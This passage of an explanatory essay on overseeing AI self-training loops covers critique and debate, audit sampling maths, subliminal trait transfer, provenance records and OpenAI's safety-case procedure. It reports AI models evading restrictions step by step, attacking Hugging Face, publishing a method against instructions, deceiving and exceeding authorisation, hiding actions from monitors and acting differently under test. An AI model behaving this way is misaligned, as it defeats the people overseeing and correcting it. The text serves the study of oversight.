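Yang and colleagues note that as outputs become longer and more difficult, even experts may need a model's help to find the errors. There is good evidence that such help can work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had a model write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic that OpenAI trained to review code. Reviewers preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

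Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a harder case, where judges could not have found the answer unaided. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge was not allowed to read. The models could quote the story, and a program confirmed that each quotation appeared in it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate.

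The debater on the right side could quote real evidence because the story contained the answer, but no text contains the answer for the alloy. Two models debating the mechanisms could both quote textbooks accurately, and the quotations would favor the textbook explanation, which is false. Debate can help a person judge which side the existing evidence supports, but an experiment would still have to supply new evidence.

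AI can also help people monitor far more activity than they could read. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers check a model's activations at every token. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events, and serious cases go to human teams. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. It looks for unauthorised access and destructive behaviour, so a false explanation of the alloy would not trigger an alert.

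### How many items must an auditor read?

An audit is a check on a sample of what the filter kept. If a share p of the kept items is wrong, a random sample of n items contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an auditor reads 300 items and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, or 6,000 errors in DeepSeek-AI's 600,000 reasoning examples. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, or 60 errors, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 items without finding an error, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each. If the auditor found a single error, the required sample would grow to about 47,000.

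| Clean items in the sample | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors possible among 600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 57,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 60 |

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If an auditor misses 30% of them, as the volunteers did with rare targets, 300 apparently clean items only show that the true rate is below about 1.4%. And if the auditor shares a misconception with the model, the audit cannot detect the resulting errors, however large the sample.

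Random samples take so much work to check that auditors have to concentrate on the items most likely to be wrong. Suppose a filter keeps 100,000 explanations, and 2,000 of them make a claim without a source. Suppose also that 5% of those 2,000 are wrong, which gives 100 errors, while the other 98,000 contain only 10. A random sample of 300 from the whole set has a 72% chance of containing no errors. If the auditor draws all 300 from the 2,000 instead, the sample will contain 15 errors on average and almost certainly at least one.

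The 5% error rate applies only to the risky group, so the auditor must not report it for the whole set. The group makes up 2% of the items, and its errors add 0.1 percentage points (2% × 5%) to the overall rate.

Sampling by risk can find only the kinds of error that somebody expected. Suppose 500 of the other 98,000 items repeat a false textbook explanation and cite the textbook correctly. Having a source puts them in the low-risk group, so an auditor who read only risky items would never see them. A developer could take 200 items from the risky group and 100 at random from the rest, but those 100 would still have a 60% chance of including none of the 500. Some other signals of risk, such as disagreement between verifiers or a sudden change in the model's answers on a topic since the last round, don't depend on sources.

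### What no single item reveals

People need to compare whole training sets to find problems that are invisible in each item, because a larger audit would not reveal them. In the example of the vivid explanations, a reviewer could approve every one and never notice that the plain ones had gone. The comparison could measure, for instance, how many explanations give impurities as the cause, how long the explanations are and how many different methods they use.

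In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A program discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although no list had anything to do with owls.

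Harmful traits passed through in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful advice, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning about mathematics problems. Other models that examined the data could not reliably detect the trait.

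The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher is the base model after a small change Δ to its weights. On any input, this alters the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that starts from the same base and learns to copy those outputs (with squared error as its loss) moves its weights in the direction Jᵀ(JΔ). The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's change is

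Δ · Jᵀ(JΔ) = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. So copying the teacher on any input at all, including lists of numbers, moves the student partly towards everything the teacher learned. With a different base model, J is different and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for one small step of training, so it does not guarantee the effect over a long run.

Traits passed most easily between models that share a base, as the generator and the next model normally do in a self-training loop. The developer may also be unaware of the trait. If one version has learned to cheat from a flawed test, its correct and harmless outputs could carry some of that tendency into the next version, even after a filter has removed every example of cheating.

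A later paper, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the effect is fragile. It traced the effect to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different traits would have written different things. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the transfer, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. A developer can reword prompts without knowing which trait to look for, but the researchers found the critical tokens by comparing teachers whose traits they already knew.

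Reviewing an agent's actions one at a time has a similar weakness. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that got around a restriction through a series of steps. Each step could look acceptable, but nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence. A filter for agents' training data would also have to review whole sequences of actions.

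### Recording where each item came from

If reviewers can't see a trait in the data, they can still find out which model wrote the data. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, so that they can remove the effects of its outputs. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, gives data generation and grading as examples of such uses. Without a record of these uses, a developer who discovered a problem in one version of a model would have to guess which of the 600,000 examples that version had written or approved.

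Besides each claim's status and date, the record must include the generator's version and the filter's version and result. It must also be protected against mistakes and tampering. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI suggests keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.

A developer's own records don't cover what other companies do with a model's output. In one incident OpenAI describes, a model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Against its instructions, it published its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record entries used the method. One of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which credited the source. The method worked, but a false idea could have spread the same way.

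In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study many models that train on each other's output. They show that the models become stable if every developer keeps its share of generated data below a limit, but that limit depends on the whole network. Suppose company A's training halves any error from company B, and B's training multiplies any error from A by 1.6. A round trip multiplies the error by 0.8, so it fades. If A starts to use more generated data and passes on 70% of each error instead of half, the factor rises to 1.12 and the error can grow, although B has changed nothing.

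Sharing data also makes the models more alike, and a second model is less useful for checking the first if it has learned the same mistakes.

### Keeping some tests outside the loop

A developer needs tests that play no part in training or selection, for the reason already seen with hidden scores. Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the model's ability, the accuracy of the feedback and the quality of the training tasks separately. To measure the accuracy of the feedback in the alloy loop, the developer would test the verifier in every round on explanations that experiments have already confirmed or refuted. If the model's scores rise while the verifier's accuracy falls, the scores are no longer good evidence of progress.

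People need to add to the collection regularly, because any fixed set of tests may leak into the training data and covers only failures that somebody thought of. When OpenAI first used its long-running model internally, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and found that improving on them also led to safer behaviour in use. In a loop that trains on hypotheses, new tests would come from new experimental results, especially ones that refuted an idea the filter had accepted.

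Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often this happens and stopping training if it reaches a set level. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or models look for failures.

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a developer has overlooked. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

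### Deciding when to stop or go back

When a model is trained on its own majority-vote answers, accuracy can collapse just as the reward jumps, so a developer who waits for the reward to fall will stop too late. People have to choose the stopping rule in advance and base it on the outside tests. They also have to give someone the authority to apply it, since pausing is expensive and the team running the training has reasons to continue.

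OpenAI's recent practice is the most detailed public example. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October.

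In September 2026, OpenAI published a set of guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

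The procedure has several steps, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes in detail:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in it, and the training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
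4. During training, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem undermines the safety case, a plan for pausing all related runs takes effect.
6. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause, and the company publishes the results.

The dissenting report is sensible because a team may believe its own case, much as a model may accept its own mistakes. But the reviewers all work for the company, and OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into effect in September. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

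These rules also concern dangerous behaviour, and they do not limit how many false statements may enter a training set. A developer could follow every step above and still train the next model on a wrong explanation for the alloy. The developer would need a separate rule for accuracy, such as pausing when the share of confirmed errors in an audit passes a set level.

Stopping a release is easier than undoing a model's influence on later ones, because a rollback has to cover the data as well as the weights. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception than in the previous model and a tendency to exceed what users had authorised. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Starting again from the base removes the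 later training's changes to the weights, but if some of the withdrawn model's outputs were in the next training set, the new model could still learn from them. Because it shares the same base, it might also inherit traits that nobody can see in the text. If an error entered in round 3 and someone found it in round 6, the developer would need the saved model from round 2 and a record of everything that later versions generated or graded.

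### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used for training. Companies use the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, to state whether they used AI-generated data and which models generated it. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission can enforce the duty from 2 August 2026.

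California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data, which must state whether they used synthetic data. Explaining what the synthetic data was for is optional. The AI company xAI challenged the law in federal court shortly before it took effect.

A developer could comply with both laws without revealing how its filter worked, how many errors an audit found, or whether it had kept conjectures separate from facts. Two companies could both report that they trained on their own models' output, even if one had checked every proof in Lean and the other had relied on a majority vote. The disclosures help outsiders trace which models learned from which others, but give them little evidence of whether the generated data was true.

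### When can people review less?

There is a good case for not having people review individual items when a formal check exists. A person who reread each proof that Lean had accepted would find almost no errors in the logic and would sometimes object to a valid step. A loop can also produce proofs far faster than people can read them, and their time would be more useful elsewhere.

A formal check covers only the question someone formalised, as the Goldbach example showed, and it can't rule out hidden traits. Cloud and colleagues did not test formal proofs, but they found that traits passed through ordinary code and mathematical reasoning. A valid proof also leaves the generator many free choices, such as variable names and the order of steps, which might carry traits too.

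Both sides can be right about different parts of the work. If a loop generates 10,000 valid proofs of 500 statements, an expert can read the 500 statements instead of the proofs. Someone still has to test the checker against deliberate attempts to fool it, compare the variety of the proofs from round to round, and examine the trained model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to mathematics. The alloy example has no such shortcut, because every new explanation needs its own evidence, and people have to decide which explanations are worth an experiment.
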